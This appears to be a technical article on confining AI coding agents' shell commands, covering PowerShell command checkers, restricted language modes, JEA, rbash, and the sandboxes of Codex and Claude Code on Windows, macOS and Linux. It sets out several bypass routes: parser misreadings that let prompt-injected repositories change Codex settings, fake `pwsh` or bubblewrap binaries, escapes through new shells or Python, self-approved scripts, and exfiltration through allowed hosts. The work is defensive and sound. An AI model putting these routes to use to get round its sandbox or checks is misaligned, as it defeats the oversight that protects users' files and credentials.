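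**Script blocks.** Developers pass script blocks to cmdlets to filter or process lists, as in the search for recently changed files. The tree includes a block's contents, but `FindAll`, the parser's search function, searches nested blocks only if a setting is on. A checker that turns it off will miss whatever those blocks contain. A script can also build a block from text while it runs, in which case the tree doesn't include the finished code.

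**Remote sessions.** `Invoke-Command` can send a script block to another computer. Coding agents rarely need this, but developers who maintain build servers may use it every day. The checker can examine the block's structure, which it usually can't do with `ssh` in bash because the remote command is often a quoted string. But it can't tell which aliases and programs the other computer has, and a sandbox on the developer's machine doesn't limit what the code does there. PowerShell can also import commands from a remote session by creating local functions that run them on the other computer, so later commands may appear to be local.

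### Research on static analysis of PowerShell

Static analysis means evaluating code without executing it, and in PowerShell this usually involves the syntax tree, according to *Static analysis*, part of a PowerShell textbook from Packt. Much of the research has been about malware. In 2017, *PowerShell Obfuscation Detection Using Science* reported that most detection still searched event logs for fixed strings and text patterns. Attackers can defeat such searches with obfuscation, which rewrites a script to look different but do the same thing.

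Researchers then tried to make better use of a script's structure. *AST-Based Deep Learning for Detecting Malicious PowerShell* (2018) used data from the security company Palo Alto Networks and argued for giving classifiers syntax trees rather than text alone. *Detecting PowerShell-based Fileless Cryptojacking Attacks Using Machine Learning* (2026) applied the idea to scripts that run in memory and use a victim's computer to mine cryptocurrency. After further training with syntax trees, CodeBERT, a language model trained on code, found a large share of the malicious scripts (high recall).

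A command checker needs a very low false-positive rate as well as high recall, because almost all of an agent's commands are harmless and blocking even a small share of them can cause many interruptions. Destructive commands also don't have to resemble malware. For example, the `rmdir` command that emptied a user's C: drive was a routine clean-up with a quoting error.

Other researchers have tried to recover the plain form of obfuscated scripts. *Invoke-Deobfuscation* uses the syntax tree to find obfuscated pieces whose values it can recover. According to the paper, earlier tools failed because they identified the wrong pieces, recovered them incorrectly or put the results in the wrong places.

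*PowerPeeler* (2024) combines the tree with execution. It parses a script, runs it in a modified copy of PowerShell 7 and records the values each piece produces. It disables commands such as `Restart-Computer` that would cut the analysis short. Running the script provides values that a static analyser would have to work out, but a command checker must decide before the command runs. The checker could try the command in a disposable virtual machine first, but this would be slow, and the command might behave differently there because the files and installed programs differ.

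A harness can handle disguised commands more simply than antivirus software can, by rejecting them and having the model rewrite them plainly. An agent has no good reason to assemble the name `Get-Date` from fragments, so the checker only has to detect that a command computes a name, which is much easier than working out the name.

PSScriptAnalyzer, Microsoft's static checker for people who write scripts, finds insecure coding habits rather than malware. *Lightweight Yet Secure* (2026) tested whether language models could reproduce the security findings of version 1.23.0 when prompts gave them no information about its rules, the rules' names, or full descriptions. This measures how well a model can imitate the analyser, not whether a script is safe to run. A harness that needs the findings can run PSScriptAnalyzer directly.

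### Refusing unknown constructs or allowing known types

**Refusing whatever the checker doesn't recognise** is the more cautious policy. The checker recognises a short list of constructs, such as plain commands with fixed arguments, and asks the user or rejects the command when it finds anything else. The designer doesn't have to anticipate every dangerous type, and a new language feature triggers a prompt or a rejection instead of creating a security hole.

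The policy works only if the checker detects when it has failed to interpret something, and in two past cases Codex's checker didn't. *fix* (Bolin, 2025), a note on a change to Codex's code, describes one involving a PowerShell parser that OpenAI had written by hand. Codex used the parser to reduce a script to a list of simple program calls, then checked each call. The parser didn't recognise `@(...)`, which can contain a whole command, and treated it as an ordinary word. Codex therefore classified an `ls` command as safe even when its argument started another program. Bolin replaced the parser with a script that calls PowerShell's own parser.

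The second error involved `--%`, the token that turns off PowerShell's parsing for the rest of the line. MITRE's *CVE-2026-19591* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws, says that Codex interpreted the token differently from PowerShell and so classified some unsafe commands as safe. If Codex followed instructions in a malicious repository, it could run, without asking the user, a Git command that wrote to a file. Where the sandbox permitted the write, the command could change Codex's settings so that Codex later ran the attacker's code. The flaw affected versions up to 0.130.0, which was released well after Bolin's change, so a checker that uses PowerShell's parser can still approve unsafe commands if it misinterprets the result.

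Codex later adopted a stricter policy. According to *The Windows Sandbox Deep Dive* (2026), it has required approval since version 0.142.2 for PowerShell commands that contain executable code its checker can't inspect. Examples include encoded commands, script blocks built from text, and script files loaded from elsewhere.

The same article describes a risk in running the parser itself. On macOS and Linux, a repository could contain its own program named `pwsh`, and Codex could run it while checking a command, before the sandbox applied. OpenAI fixed this by no longer using its PowerShell checker on those systems. A designer who still needs such a checker there should start PowerShell from a fixed, trusted location.

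The main drawback of refusing unknown constructs is that it blocks a lot of ordinary work. The PowerShell search for recently changed files calls `AddDays`, so a strict checker would reject it. If every rejection triggered an approval prompt, Windows users would again have to approve nearly every command, as Wiesen recalls them doing before Codex's sandbox.

The harness can prompt the user less often by returning the reason for a rejection to the model. For this search, the model could replace the method call with `(Get-Date) - (New-TimeSpan -Days 1)`, which uses only cmdlets and a minus sign. The rejection would then add one step for the model instead of interrupting the user. But the model might switch to a Python script, which the checker is even less able to analyze, so the harness should apply a similar policy to interpreters.

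**Allowing known types** lets the agent do more ordinary work. The designer lists .NET types that only calculate, such as those for dates, numbers and text, and the checker permits their methods. Building the list takes effort, and a mistake in it can lead the checker to approve something harmful.

Listing whole types is risky because one type can have both harmless and harmful methods. Microsoft's *Using Static Classes and Methods* introduces `System.Environment` with examples that read the Windows version and check whether the computer is shutting down, but the same type can change a user's saved environment variables. `System.IO.Path` mostly manipulates text, but its `GetTempFileName` method creates a file. The list should name individual methods for any type that can do more than calculate.

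The checker also has to determine the type of each object. It could assume that `Get-Date` returns a date and therefore allow `AddDays`, but `Get-Date` returns text if the command specifies a format. Each such assumption lets the checker allow more useful commands but adds another way for it to be wrong.

A designer can combine the policies by refusing unknown constructs in general and allowing a small list of methods that agents use often. The following division would be a reasonable starting point for a tool that has no sandbox:

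| Construct | Run without asking | Ask, or return to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Method of a named type | listed methods, such as `[math]::Sqrt` | all others |
| Method of an object | listed methods, if the type is clear | unknown types |
| Object creation | listed .NET types | other .NET types and all COM objects |
| WMI | queries about the local machine | method calls, and queries to other machines |
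| Compiled code | loading a listed standard library | compiling source code or loading other files |
| Computed name | none | all |
| Script block | blocks in which every part passes | blocks built from text |
| Remote session | none | all |

The row for computed names is strict because a model can usually write the name out instead. The checker should still apply its normal rules to a written-out name, so a quoted path to `git.exe` shouldn't give the agent more freedom than `git` does.

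A sandbox would let the designer make the list longer, because a mistake would do less damage. PowerShell's Constrained Language Mode also limits which types a command can use, but it checks them while the command runs, when each object's actual type is known.

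## Deciding how far to trust restricted shell modes

Constrained Language Mode is one of several modes that limit what a shell can do. These modes differ most in where the restriction comes from. If a harness sets a mode inside one session, a command in that session can usually escape by starting another shell, whereas a mode that an administrator imposes through Windows policy also applies to every new PowerShell process.

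### Execution policy

PowerShell's execution policy controls when it loads configuration files and runs scripts. `Restricted`, the default on Windows desktops and laptops, allows individual commands but no scripts. `RemoteSigned`, the default on Windows Server, allows scripts written on the machine but requires a trusted publisher's signature on scripts marked as downloaded. `AllSigned` requires a signature on every script, and `Bypass` allows everything without a warning.

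Microsoft says that PowerShell's execution policy "isn't a security system that restricts user actions", because a user who can't run a script can type its contents instead. A shell tool normally sends commands to PowerShell as text, not as script files, so an agent's `Remove-Item` command would run even under the `Restricted` policy.

Microsoft's *PowerShell's Security Guiding Principles* (2008) compares execution policy to a seatbelt, which the wearer can take off. The policy is meant to stop an attacker from getting a user to run an unapproved script. Because the user controls PowerShell, it can't also confine the user. Windows accounts set those limits instead. PowerShell also treats whatever the user types as trusted, and an agent's commands arrive the same way.

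Claude Code sets the execution policy to `Bypass` only for the PowerShell process it starts. According to Anthropic, this lets scripts and module imports work on a default Windows installation without changing the machine's setting. Otherwise, an agent on a laptop set to `Restricted` couldn't run a project's PowerShell build script. Microsoft intends `Bypass` partly for programs that have their own security model, and a harness with a command checker fits that description. The harness must then check which scripts are safe to run.

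Claude Code's PowerShell uses the `Bypass` setting, which mainly removes the check on downloaded scripts. If a developer downloads a repository as an archive in a browser, and the archive program copies the download mark to the extracted files, `RemoteSigned` would block an unsigned script from that repository, but `Bypass` lets it run. The loss is fairly small because many command-line programs never write the mark. Child processes inherit the setting, so it also applies if a build script starts another PowerShell process.

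`Bypass` leaves Claude Code's permission rules, AMSI scanning and Constrained Language Mode in place, and gives the agent no new rights to files. It also doesn't override Group Policy, the system through which administrators configure company computers, so if Group Policy requires signed scripts, unsigned ones still fail in Claude Code. To get the same protection from an execution policy set only on the local machine, an administrator has to move the setting to Group Policy or set `CLAUDE_CODE_POWERSHELL_RESPECT_EXECUTION_POLICY` to 1. Either measure stops an agent from carelessly running an unsigned script file, but an agent looking for a workaround could still read the file and send its contents as commands.

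### What Constrained Language Mode blocks

Constrained Language Mode leaves most of the PowerShell language available, including variables, loops and functions. It restricts the objects that commands can use. Microsoft publishes a list of fewer than 100 approved .NET types, mostly for text, numbers, dates and the declarations that scripts use. Commands can read properties of other objects but can't call their methods, apart from `ToString`. Applied to some of the examples above, the list has these effects:

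| Command | In Constrained Language Mode |
|---|---|
| `(Get-Date).AddDays(-1)` | runs, because the date type is approved |
| `[math]::Sqrt(16)` | fails, although it only calculates |
| `[System.IO.File]::ReadAllText(...)` | fails |
| `(Get-Process Notepad).Kill()` | fails |
| `Get-Content notes.txt` | runs |
| `Remove-Item` on a folder in the user's profile | runs |

The last row matters most for an agent that makes mistakes. Microsoft says cmdlets in Windows modules keep complete access to system resources, with a few exceptions, and separate programs run normally. The mode therefore wouldn't have stopped the `rmdir` command that emptied a user's C: drive.

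The mode does make commands easier to check. A command can no longer delete a file by calling a method on the object that `Get-ChildItem` returns, so it usually has to call a cmdlet or a program, which a rule can match by name. But the mode still allows three types of COM object, and one of them, `Scripting.FileSystemObject`, can delete files. It also allows WMI types, and some WMI methods start programs. A checker still needs rules for these COM and WMI calls.

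A harness can turn on PowerShell's constrained language mode by setting a property at the start of a session. Microsoft's *PowerShell Constrained Language Mode* (2017) demonstrates this but warns that it "is not secure", because a user can start another PowerShell session in full language mode. Even within one process, the setting covers only one runspace, the environment in which PowerShell executes commands. *Security features* explains that each runspace has its own language mode and that new ones default to full language unless a system policy applies. When constrained mode is on without such a policy, PowerShell blocks `Start-Job`, which runs a command in a new process, but it can't block every program that might start a shell.

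Setting the mode by hand can still help with honest mistakes, because the model can replace a failed .NET call with a cmdlet. But an agent following injected instructions can easily escape the mode, so a designer shouldn't count this setting as protection against prompt injection.

### When Windows policy imposes the mode

App Control for Business (Windows Defender Application Control in older documentation) lets an administrator specify which programs and scripts may run on a machine, for example those with a particular publisher's signature. When PowerShell detects such a policy, it runs typed commands in Constrained Language Mode. According to Microsoft's *How App Control works with PowerShell*, version 7.3 and later can also query Windows about each script file. Depending on the result, PowerShell runs the file in full or constrained language mode, or blocks it.

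A company's policy can let approved scripts keep working while restricting everything else. An agent's command string isn't an approved file, so it runs in constrained mode. If the command starts a second PowerShell, that process detects the policy and applies the same mode. The policy also limits administrators, although they may have the rights to change it.

AppLocker is an older tool for controlling which programs and scripts run, and PowerShell responds to it similarly. Microsoft now provides only security fixes for AppLocker and recommends App Control instead. According to Microsoft's *AppLocker*, the tool is "not considered a defensible Windows security feature".

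When Microsoft handles reports of security flaws, it defines a security boundary as a separation between code and data with different levels of trust, such as between two users or two virtual machines. None of the PowerShell modes is on its list of boundaries. Microsoft classes App Control as a "security feature", so it generally intends to fix serious bypasses in security updates. It makes no such commitment for AppLocker, or for execution policy, which it classes as "defence in depth", a useful extra layer with known limits.

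Even for App Control, Microsoft's commitment doesn't cover bypasses that need administrator rights or that use a program the policy allows. Both exceptions matter for agents. If an administrator allows Python and the agent uses it to do something harmful, Microsoft considers the policy to have worked as written.

### Sessions limited to a few commands

Another approach is to let a session use only the commands on a list. PowerShell's Just Enough Administration (JEA) is a modern version of this, and Unix restricted shells are a much older one.

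With Just Enough Administration (JEA), an administrator sets up a connection point on a computer, and users open remote PowerShell sessions through it. These sessions don't allow scripts or variables, and they can't directly access PowerShell's file and registry drives unless the administrator allows it. Users can run only listed commands, and the administrator can also restrict the parameters. An example in Microsoft's *JEA Role Capabilities* lets a user restart only the DNS and print services. Restricting parameters this way is more reliable than matching a command's text, because PowerShell checks each parameter's value after parsing the command.

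JEA lets people do particular administrative jobs without making them full administrators. Commands in a session therefore often run with higher privileges than the user has, so one careless entry in the list of allowed commands can do a lot of damage. Microsoft warns against allowing `net.exe` just to let users view shared folders, because the same program can add someone to the administrators' group. A cmdlet that only lists the shares is safer.

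JEA also combines permissions differently from Claude Code. If two roles apply to a user, the session gets the commands of both, and the looser limits usually apply. In Microsoft's example, one role allows `Remove-Item` and another allows access to the file system. Neither role alone would let the user delete files, but the two together might. The agent's account also shouldn't belong to a full administrator, because full administrators can connect to the ordinary PowerShell endpoint instead, as Automox points out.

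JEA would suit an agent that collects logs or restarts services on a server, but it is a poor fit for a coding agent, which needs to edit many files and run whatever build tools a project uses. An administrator could offer one custom function that builds the project, but its body would run outside JEA's language limits and execute the repository's code, possibly with raised privileges.

On Unix, Bash can start in a restricted mode, often under the name `rbash`. According to GNU's *The Restricted Shell*, this mode prevents a user from changing directory, changing the program search path, running a program by a path that contains a slash, or redirecting output to a file. Bash itself enforces these rules, and a user can't turn them off from inside the session.

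The rules place few limits on what programs do after they start. If `cat` is allowed, it can read any file the user can, because the rules forbid slashes in command names but not in ordinary arguments. If the command is a shell script, bash runs it in a new shell without the restrictions. GNU therefore describes the mode as "only one component of a useful restricted environment". The administrator also has to limit the search path to a few verified programs, start the user in a folder they can't write to, prevent shell scripts from running, and clear environment variables that change how programs behave. GNU adds that containers and similar systems are more secure. O'Reilly's *Restricted Shells* says people rarely use restricted shells because they are hard to set up correctly.

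For a coding agent, `rbash` blocks ordinary work but leaves the larger risks in place. The agent can't enter a subfolder, redirect a program's output to a file, or start a build tool by its path inside the project. If Python is on the search path, though, the agent can do all three from Python. If the administrator removes Python and similar interpreters, the agent can't run most test suites.

The table compares what happens if a command manages to start another shell of the same kind.

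| Mode | What applies in the new shell | Position of its makers |
|---|---|---|
| Execution policy set for one process | the same setting, by inheritance | not a security system |
| Constrained Language Mode set by hand | normally the full language | defence in depth |
| The same mode with AppLocker | constrained mode | defence in depth |
| The same mode with App Control | constrained mode | security feature that Microsoft intends to fix |
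| JEA | depends on the command that started the shell | a way to delegate administrative tasks |
| Restricted bash | normally no restrictions | one part of a restricted environment |

### How restricted modes fail

A restriction can fail because an older engine that lacks it is still installed. PowerShell 2.0, for example, lacks Constrained Language Mode, which first appeared in version 3.0. Microsoft deprecated version 2.0 in 2017 but left it in Windows as an optional component for old scripts. *PowerShell 2.0 removal from Windows* (Microsoft, 2025) announced that Microsoft would remove it from Windows 11 version 24H2 starting in August 2025 and from Windows Server 2025 in September. A request for version 2.0 on an updated machine now starts version 5.1.

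Microsoft's removal of PowerShell 2.0 doesn't cover earlier releases of Windows, where an administrator still has to check for the old engine and remove it. Newer machines are worth checking too, because Microsoft offers a download that restores version 2.0 as a temporary aid for companies with old software. A harness should ask the user before it runs a command that requests another version of PowerShell.

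Trusted code can also carry out instructions from untrusted code. Under App Control, approved modules run in full language mode even when a constrained session calls them. If such a module evaluates text from its caller, the caller may be able to run code that constrained mode would block. The ScheduledJob module, which came with Windows, had a related flaw (CVE-2018-0958). An attacker could exploit the way it rebuilt .NET objects from stored data. In May 2018 Microsoft said that PowerShell now disabled the module whenever a system-wide policy set constrained mode.

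PowerShell has some general protections against this problem. For example, it always runs text passed to `Invoke-Expression` in constrained mode. Microsoft (2018) explains that PowerShell also stops an approved script from loading an unapproved one into its own scope, where the second script could use the first one's functions. But whoever approves a module still has to review it to make sure that it exports only the functions users need and that none of those functions runs its arguments as code.

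Agents regularly write scripts, so a policy that approves everything in a certain folder lets an agent approve its own code if it can write to that folder. Approval by signature is safer because editing a signed script invalidates the signature. This protection fails if the agent has access to the signing key or to a build service that signs whatever the agent submits.

Other interpreters are the most common gap in restricted shell modes on a developer's machine. Constrained Language Mode applies only to PowerShell, so a Python script can do everything the mode was supposed to prevent. App Control can govern scripts only in interpreters that check with Windows before running them. AppLocker has the same limitation, and Microsoft's *Security considerations for AppLocker* gives Office macros as an example of code AppLocker can't control. The remedy is to block interpreters the user doesn't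 need and sandbox the rest.

Microsoft publishes a list of programs to block because attackers can use them to get around App Control. According to BornCity's *Windows Defender Application Control* (2022), the list in May 2022 included `bash.exe` and `dotnet.exe`, with an exception for programs an organisation specifically needs. Developers use `dotnet.exe` to build and test .NET projects. The advice makes sense for an office computer, but many coding agents would need the exception.

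An allowed program may also be able to start a shell. Some text editors have a command for this, as do some pagers (programs that display long output one screen at a time), and GNU warns that such programs are "particularly vulnerable" choices for a restricted environment. On Windows, Microsoft's list of risky commands for JEA includes `Start-Process` and the cmdlets that call WMI methods. An administrator can replace a broad program with a function that does one job, and can remove environment variables that set which editor or pager a program opens. When many programs are allowed, checking them all is hard, and a sandbox that also covers child processes is more dependable.

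An upgrade can also break a restriction that used to work. Patch My PC, which makes update-management software, found that Windows 11 version 24H2 no longer applied Constrained Language Mode correctly under AppLocker. Typed commands still ran in constrained mode, but script files ran with the full language. The company traced the change to a new Windows check. When that check allowed a file, PowerShell skipped the older test that would have detected AppLocker's restrictions. Microsoft appears to have fixed the problem in its May 2025 security update.

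An agent could have exploited this without any special skill, because writing and running scripts is part of its normal work. An administrator who tested only a typed command would have concluded that the restriction still worked. After each Windows upgrade, administrators should test typed commands and script files separately, and they should try an operation that the mode is supposed to block instead of only reading the name of the current mode.

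### Building and testing software in constrained mode

Suppose the developer from the earlier example asks an agent to run the tests of a cloned repository, this time in Constrained Language Mode. A team can largely predict from Microsoft's documentation which steps would work, but it would have to try its own projects to be sure.

If only the language mode applies, the agent can still do most of its work. Git, compilers, package installers and test runners are separate programs, so the mode doesn't restrict what they do. The agent can also find and edit files with cmdlets. A Rust or Python project might build and pass its tests without any changes.

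Builds that use PowerShell scripts are more likely to fail, because the scripts can't define a class, compile C# code with `Add-Type`, call methods of unapproved types or import a plain script file as a module. The agent can adapt its own commands, but rewriting the project's build scripts to suit one laptop would leave the developer with changes they didn't request.

The language mode doesn't restrict hostile code that runs outside PowerShell, such as a malicious Python package. App Control could stop some of it, because it also controls which programs may run, but it interferes much more with development. For example, compiling a Rust project creates a new, unsigned program, so a strict policy would let the compiler finish but block the tests. The administrator could have every build signed automatically or allow any program in the build folder, but either choice would also approve harmful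 code that a dependency has added to the build. With Python or JavaScript, the policy has to allow the interpreter before any test can run, and the interpreter can then run a dependency's harmful code too.

The harness's own checker may also fail under App Control. A checker that uses a PowerShell script to call PowerShell's parser, as Codex's did after Bolin's change, depends on .NET types that aren't on the approved list. The script would fail in constrained mode, and the checker should then refuse the command instead of treating the missing result as approval. Ansible's *Windows App Control* explains that Ansible, a tool that configures many machines at once, needs its PowerShell scripts signed to work under such a policy. A harness could also sign its checking script, or call the parser from a separate program that the policy allows.

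A team can use App Control's audit mode to find out what a policy would break before enforcing it. In this mode, scripts run without restrictions, and PowerShell 7.4 and later record in the Windows event log what the policy would have restricted. Running an agent normally in audit mode for a few days would show how many build scripts need changes or approval. An agent that mostly runs a company's signed maintenance scripts may need very few changes or approvals, and App Control could be a strong defence for it. For an agent that compiles and tests new code all day, constrained mode is mainly useful for keeping PowerShell commands simple enough to check.

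## Confining commands with the operating system

A sandbox also restricts the other interpreters that Constrained Language Mode leaves unrestricted, because the operating system applies the sandbox's limits to every process a command starts.

macOS and Linux have ready-made tools for building a sandbox. Windows had nothing suitable when OpenAI wanted to confine Codex there, so OpenAI assembled a sandbox from user accounts, file permissions and firewall rules.

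### What an agent's sandbox has to allow and forbid

An agent's sandbox needs network limits to keep commands from sending out the files they can read. It also needs file limits because, as Anthropic explains, an agent without them could escape the sandbox and regain network access. For example, it could edit a start-up file that runs the next time the user opens a terminal.

The same kind of escape is possible inside the project, where the agent needs write access. Git runs hooks from the `.git` folder, and the harness loads some of its settings from the project. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox therefore blocks writes to the harness's settings, shell start-up files, and Git's hooks and configuration, even in folders that commands can otherwise change. No allow rule overrides this protection. But it can't cover every file that might run later. For example, a sandboxed agent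 can still edit the project's build script, which the developer may then run in an ordinary terminal.

Ordinary tools also have to work inside the sandbox, or users will turn it off. Compilers and package installers write temporary files, so Claude Code lets sandboxed commands write to a temporary folder as well as the project. Docker doesn't work in its sandbox, and neither does watchman, a program that some test runners use to detect changed files.

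When a command fails in the sandbox, the model can request a retry outside it. In Manual mode, the user normally gets a prompt, but an allow rule that matches the command also approves the retry. A team that added an allow rule for `curl` to avoid prompts may therefore have also allowed it to run without network limits. Administrators can disable these retries.

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. If it is turned on but can't start, for example because a package is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it by default. The `failIfUnavailable` setting makes the harness exit instead. The sandbox covers only shell commands, so the harness's own file tools, its hooks and any local plug-in servers run outside it.

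### Sandboxes on macOS and Linux

macOS includes a sandbox called Seatbelt. The harness writes a policy that lists the permitted file and network operations, then starts the command under that policy, which the kernel enforces on the command and its descendants. OpenAI can change Codex's limits by generating a different policy file, without altering permissions on the disk. The main difficulty for a designer is the lack of documentation. The programmer Simon Willison, in a note on the first release of Codex's command-line program, called the macOS program that applies these policies "grossly under-documented" (Willison (2025)).

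Linux has several mechanisms that a designer can combine:

- **bubblewrap** is a program that gives a command its own view of the file system. The harness chooses which folders appear in that view and which of them are read-only. It can also start the command in a network namespace, a separate set of network connections that may be empty.
- **Landlock** is a kernel feature that lets a process give up access to files, for itself and its descendants.
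- **seccomp** filters the requests that a program makes to the kernel, so it can stop a program from opening certain kinds of connection.

*OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) reports that in December 2025 Codex used Landlock to limit file access and seccomp to block the network. Codex moved to bubblewrap in version 0.115. Claude Code also uses bubblewrap, with an optional seccomp filter that blocks Unix sockets, which programs on the same machine use to communicate.

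None of these mechanisms requires the harness to run as an administrator, but an administrator sometimes has to set them up. On Ubuntu 24.04 and later, the default security policy stops bubblewrap from creating the namespaces it needs, so an administrator has to add an exception.

To limit network access, Claude Code runs sandboxed commands on Linux in a namespace with no network connection, and on macOS it uses Seatbelt to block direct connections. On both systems, the commands can reach only a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards connections to hosts on an allowed list. Tools such as `npm` find the proxy through environment variables. A tool that ignores those variables can't connect at all, so it can't bypass the allowed list, but this also breaks most database drivers.

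The proxy can normally check only the host name that a command requests, because it doesn't decrypt traffic. Code in the sandbox may therefore be able to request an allowed host but reach another one behind the same service. An attacker could also send stolen data to an allowed host, for example to their own account on GitHub. OpenAI says it requires its own staff to keep Codex in the sandbox, with a network policy that allows expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

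The program that builds the sandbox also needs protection. If the harness finds bubblewrap by searching a list of folders, and the agent can write to one of them, the agent could put a fake copy there. Windows Forum's *Codex CLI 0.162.0 Hardens Linux Sandbox and Fixes Windows PowerShell Issues* (2026) reports that OpenAI fixed this flaw in October 2026. The fix is the same as for the earlier problem with a repository's own `pwsh` program.

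### The Windows tools that OpenAI rejected

Codex had sandboxes on macOS and Linux before it had one on Windows. Wiesen describes three Windows features that OpenAI considered and rejected.

AppContainer is the Windows sandbox for apps. Windows strictly limits a sandboxed app to the resources it has declared. This works well when the developer knows in advance what the app will need. But a coding agent may run Git, Python, a compiler and whatever else the project requires, so nobody can write the declaration beforehand.

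Windows Sandbox is a virtual machine with a fresh Windows desktop. It can run almost any software, and Windows discards all changes when the session ends. But Codex needs to work on the developer's actual files with the developer's installed tools, and OpenAI would have had to build a way to make both available in the virtual machine. Windows Home doesn't include Windows Sandbox, so users of that edition couldn't have used it.

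Integrity levels came closest. Windows labels every process and file with a level of trust, such as low, medium or high, and stops a process from writing to anything with a higher label. OpenAI could have run Codex's commands at low integrity and relabelled the project folder as low, which would have protected the rest of the disk without requiring administrator rights. But the folder's new label would apply to every program on the machine, so any other low-integrity process, such as a browser component deliberately run at that level, could also write to the developer's source code.

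OpenAI needed a permission that applied to Codex's commands and to nothing else.

### A write check with two parts

Windows attaches an access token to every process. The token contains the process's privileges and the security identifiers (SIDs) of its user and groups. Each file has an access control list (ACL), which specifies what the user or group with each listed SID may do to the file. When a process tries to open a file, Windows checks the token against the ACL.

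A SID doesn't have to belong to a real person or group. OpenAI's first version created a synthetic one, called `sandbox-write`, and added it to the ACLs of the folders where the agent may work. Nothing else on the machine uses that SID, so the new entries don't give any other program more access.

Codex then started each command with a write-restricted token. A token of this kind contains a second list of SIDs, and Windows performs an extra check whenever the process tries to write. The write succeeds only if both of these conditions hold:

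1. The user who owns the token may write to the file.
2. At least one SID on the restricted list may also write to it.

The restricted list contained three SIDs: `sandbox-write`, one for the current login session, and Everyone, a built-in group that covers practically all users. Wiesen doesn't explain why Everyone is there, but ordinary programs probably need it to write to system objects whose permissions name that group.

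Suppose a developer called Ana runs Codex in `C:\Users\ana\project`, and a command tries to change three files:

| File | May Ana write to it? | May a SID on the restricted list? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `project\app.py` | yes | yes, `sandbox-write` | the write succeeds |
| `project\.git\config` | yes | no, the ACL denies `sandbox-write` | the write fails |
| `Documents\accounts.xlsx` | yes | no, the ACL doesn't mention any of them | the write fails |

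Without the second condition, all three writes would succeed, because Ana owns the files. The `.git` folder would normally inherit permissions from the project, so OpenAI's setup adds an explicit denial to it and to two folders that hold settings for Codex and other agents.

If a sandbox blocks the whole `.git` folder, commits have to run outside the sandbox, because `git commit` writes to that folder. Claude Code blocks only Git's hooks and configuration, so the agent can commit from inside.

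The spreadsheet is safe only because its ACL doesn't let Everyone write to it. If Ana had given Everyone write access to a folder, perhaps to share it with another account, a sandboxed command could write there too. OpenAI says that Codex warns about such folders and recommends removing the permission.

Registry keys also have ACLs, so the check applies to them too. If a hostile test in the cloned repository from the earlier example tried to add a start-up entry to the developer's part of the registry, the attempt should fail, because that part normally gives write access to the developer but not to Everyone.

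Reads get no extra check, so a command can read everything Ana can, including any access tokens in her profile. Preventing theft therefore depends on the network limits.

### Why the first network limits were only advisory

OpenAI wanted the first version to work without administrator rights, which ruled out Windows Firewall. Codex instead tried to make network tools fail by changing their environment. It set the proxy variables to an address where nothing was listening, replaced Git's SSH command with one that always fails, and put a folder of dummy `ssh` and `scp` programs at the front of the search path.

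These changes stopped many ordinary tools, but in Codex's first Windows version, a program that opened its own connection bypassed them and had full internet access. Hostile code could exploit this deliberately, and Wiesen notes that many harmless programs would also get through because they do their own networking. Claude Code also uses proxy variables, but on Linux, a tool that ignores them has no network access.

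A firewall rule was the obvious remedy, but none of the available rules fitted:

- A rule can't select processes by the SIDs on a restricted list, so it couldn't pick out tokens containing `sandbox-write`.
- A rule for `codex.exe` wouldn't cover Git or Python, and a rule for `python.exe` would also block the developer's own Python programs.
- A rule for the user would cut off everything the developer runs, since sandboxed commands ran under the developer's account.
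- A rule for certain ports or addresses would block the wrong thing, because OpenAI wanted to block all outgoing traffic from one set of processes.

Windows Firewall can block traffic from a single account, so OpenAI set up a separate account to run sandboxed commands. Creating that account requires administrator rights, a requirement OpenAI accepted.

### The redesign with two local users

OpenAI's current design, which it calls the elevated sandbox, creates two local Windows users. Commands without network permission run as `CodexSandboxOffline`, and a firewall rule blocks all outgoing traffic from that user. Commands with network permission run as `CodexSandboxOnline`, which the rule doesn't cover.

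A separate setup program does the work that needs administrator rights, so Windows shows its administrator prompt only for setup and the harness runs without those rights. The setup program creates the synthetic SID, the two users and the firewall rules. It encrypts the new users' passwords and stores them where neither sandbox user can read them. Otherwise, a command running offline might get the online user's password and use it to bypass the firewall.

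Starting a command as another user turned out to be awkward. The harness runs as the developer, and although it could create a restricted token for a sandbox user, Windows wouldn't reliably let it start a process with that token. OpenAI solved this with another small program, the command runner:

1. The harness logs in as the sandbox user and starts the command runner under that account.
2. The runner makes a write-restricted copy of its own token, with the same kind of restricted list as before.
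3. The runner starts the agent's command with the restricted token, and the command's descendants inherit it.

The two-part check still applies, but its first part now tests the sandbox user's access instead of Ana's. For `app.py`, both the sandbox user and `sandbox-write` need write permission. The spreadsheet now fails both parts because the sandbox user can at most read Ana's documents.

The restricted token remains useful even with a separate account. By default, any signed-in account can modify folders created directly under `C:\`, where many developers keep projects. The sandbox user would therefore pass the first part of the check, but Windows would still block the write because the restricted list doesn't include the group that covers signed-in accounts.

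The separate account also helps protect the developer's domain credentials, which the firewall rule wasn't designed to do. A local sandbox user has no domain credentials, so a command that looks up a UNC path shouldn't sign in as the developer. But a build that uses the developer's domain login to fetch packages from an internal server may stop working.

### What the Windows sandbox costs

Codex has always let commands read what the user can read, but the new accounts broke this because Windows stops users from reading each other's profiles. To restore it, OpenAI's setup program grants the sandbox users read access to the developer's profile, the Windows folder and the folders for installed programs. Updating so many permissions is slow, so it happens in the background, and a command that runs before this finishes may fail to read a file. The list of folders is deliberately incomplete, but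 a user can add another for the current session with a Codex command.

Granting access this broadly caused a problem with SSH keys. OpenSSH, the usual SSH program, gives a warning if other users can read a private key, and the sandbox users counted as other users. In February 2026, after a user reported the problem, OpenAI stopped granting access to the `.ssh` folder and a few others. This probably also improved security, since those folders hold some of the most valuable files in the profile.

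Other secrets remain readable because many developer tools keep access tokens in plain text. Windows can encrypt data so that only the account that saved it can decrypt it, which would make the file useless to a sandbox user. The firewall stops a command from sending plain-text tokens out while it runs offline. But if the user approves network access for an install command, hostile code in a package could read a token and send it out, unless something else limits the hosts it can contact. A network proxy can enforce such a limit, and *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) lists one among the sandbox's current parts.

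The remaining drawbacks come from storing the policy in file permissions. Adding ACL entries to a large project takes time, and the entries stay on the disk. Changing the policy can mean updating them all again, whereas Codex on macOS only has to generate a new policy file. OpenAI also says that a working sandbox may stop working after a repository is moved or the machine's permissions change.

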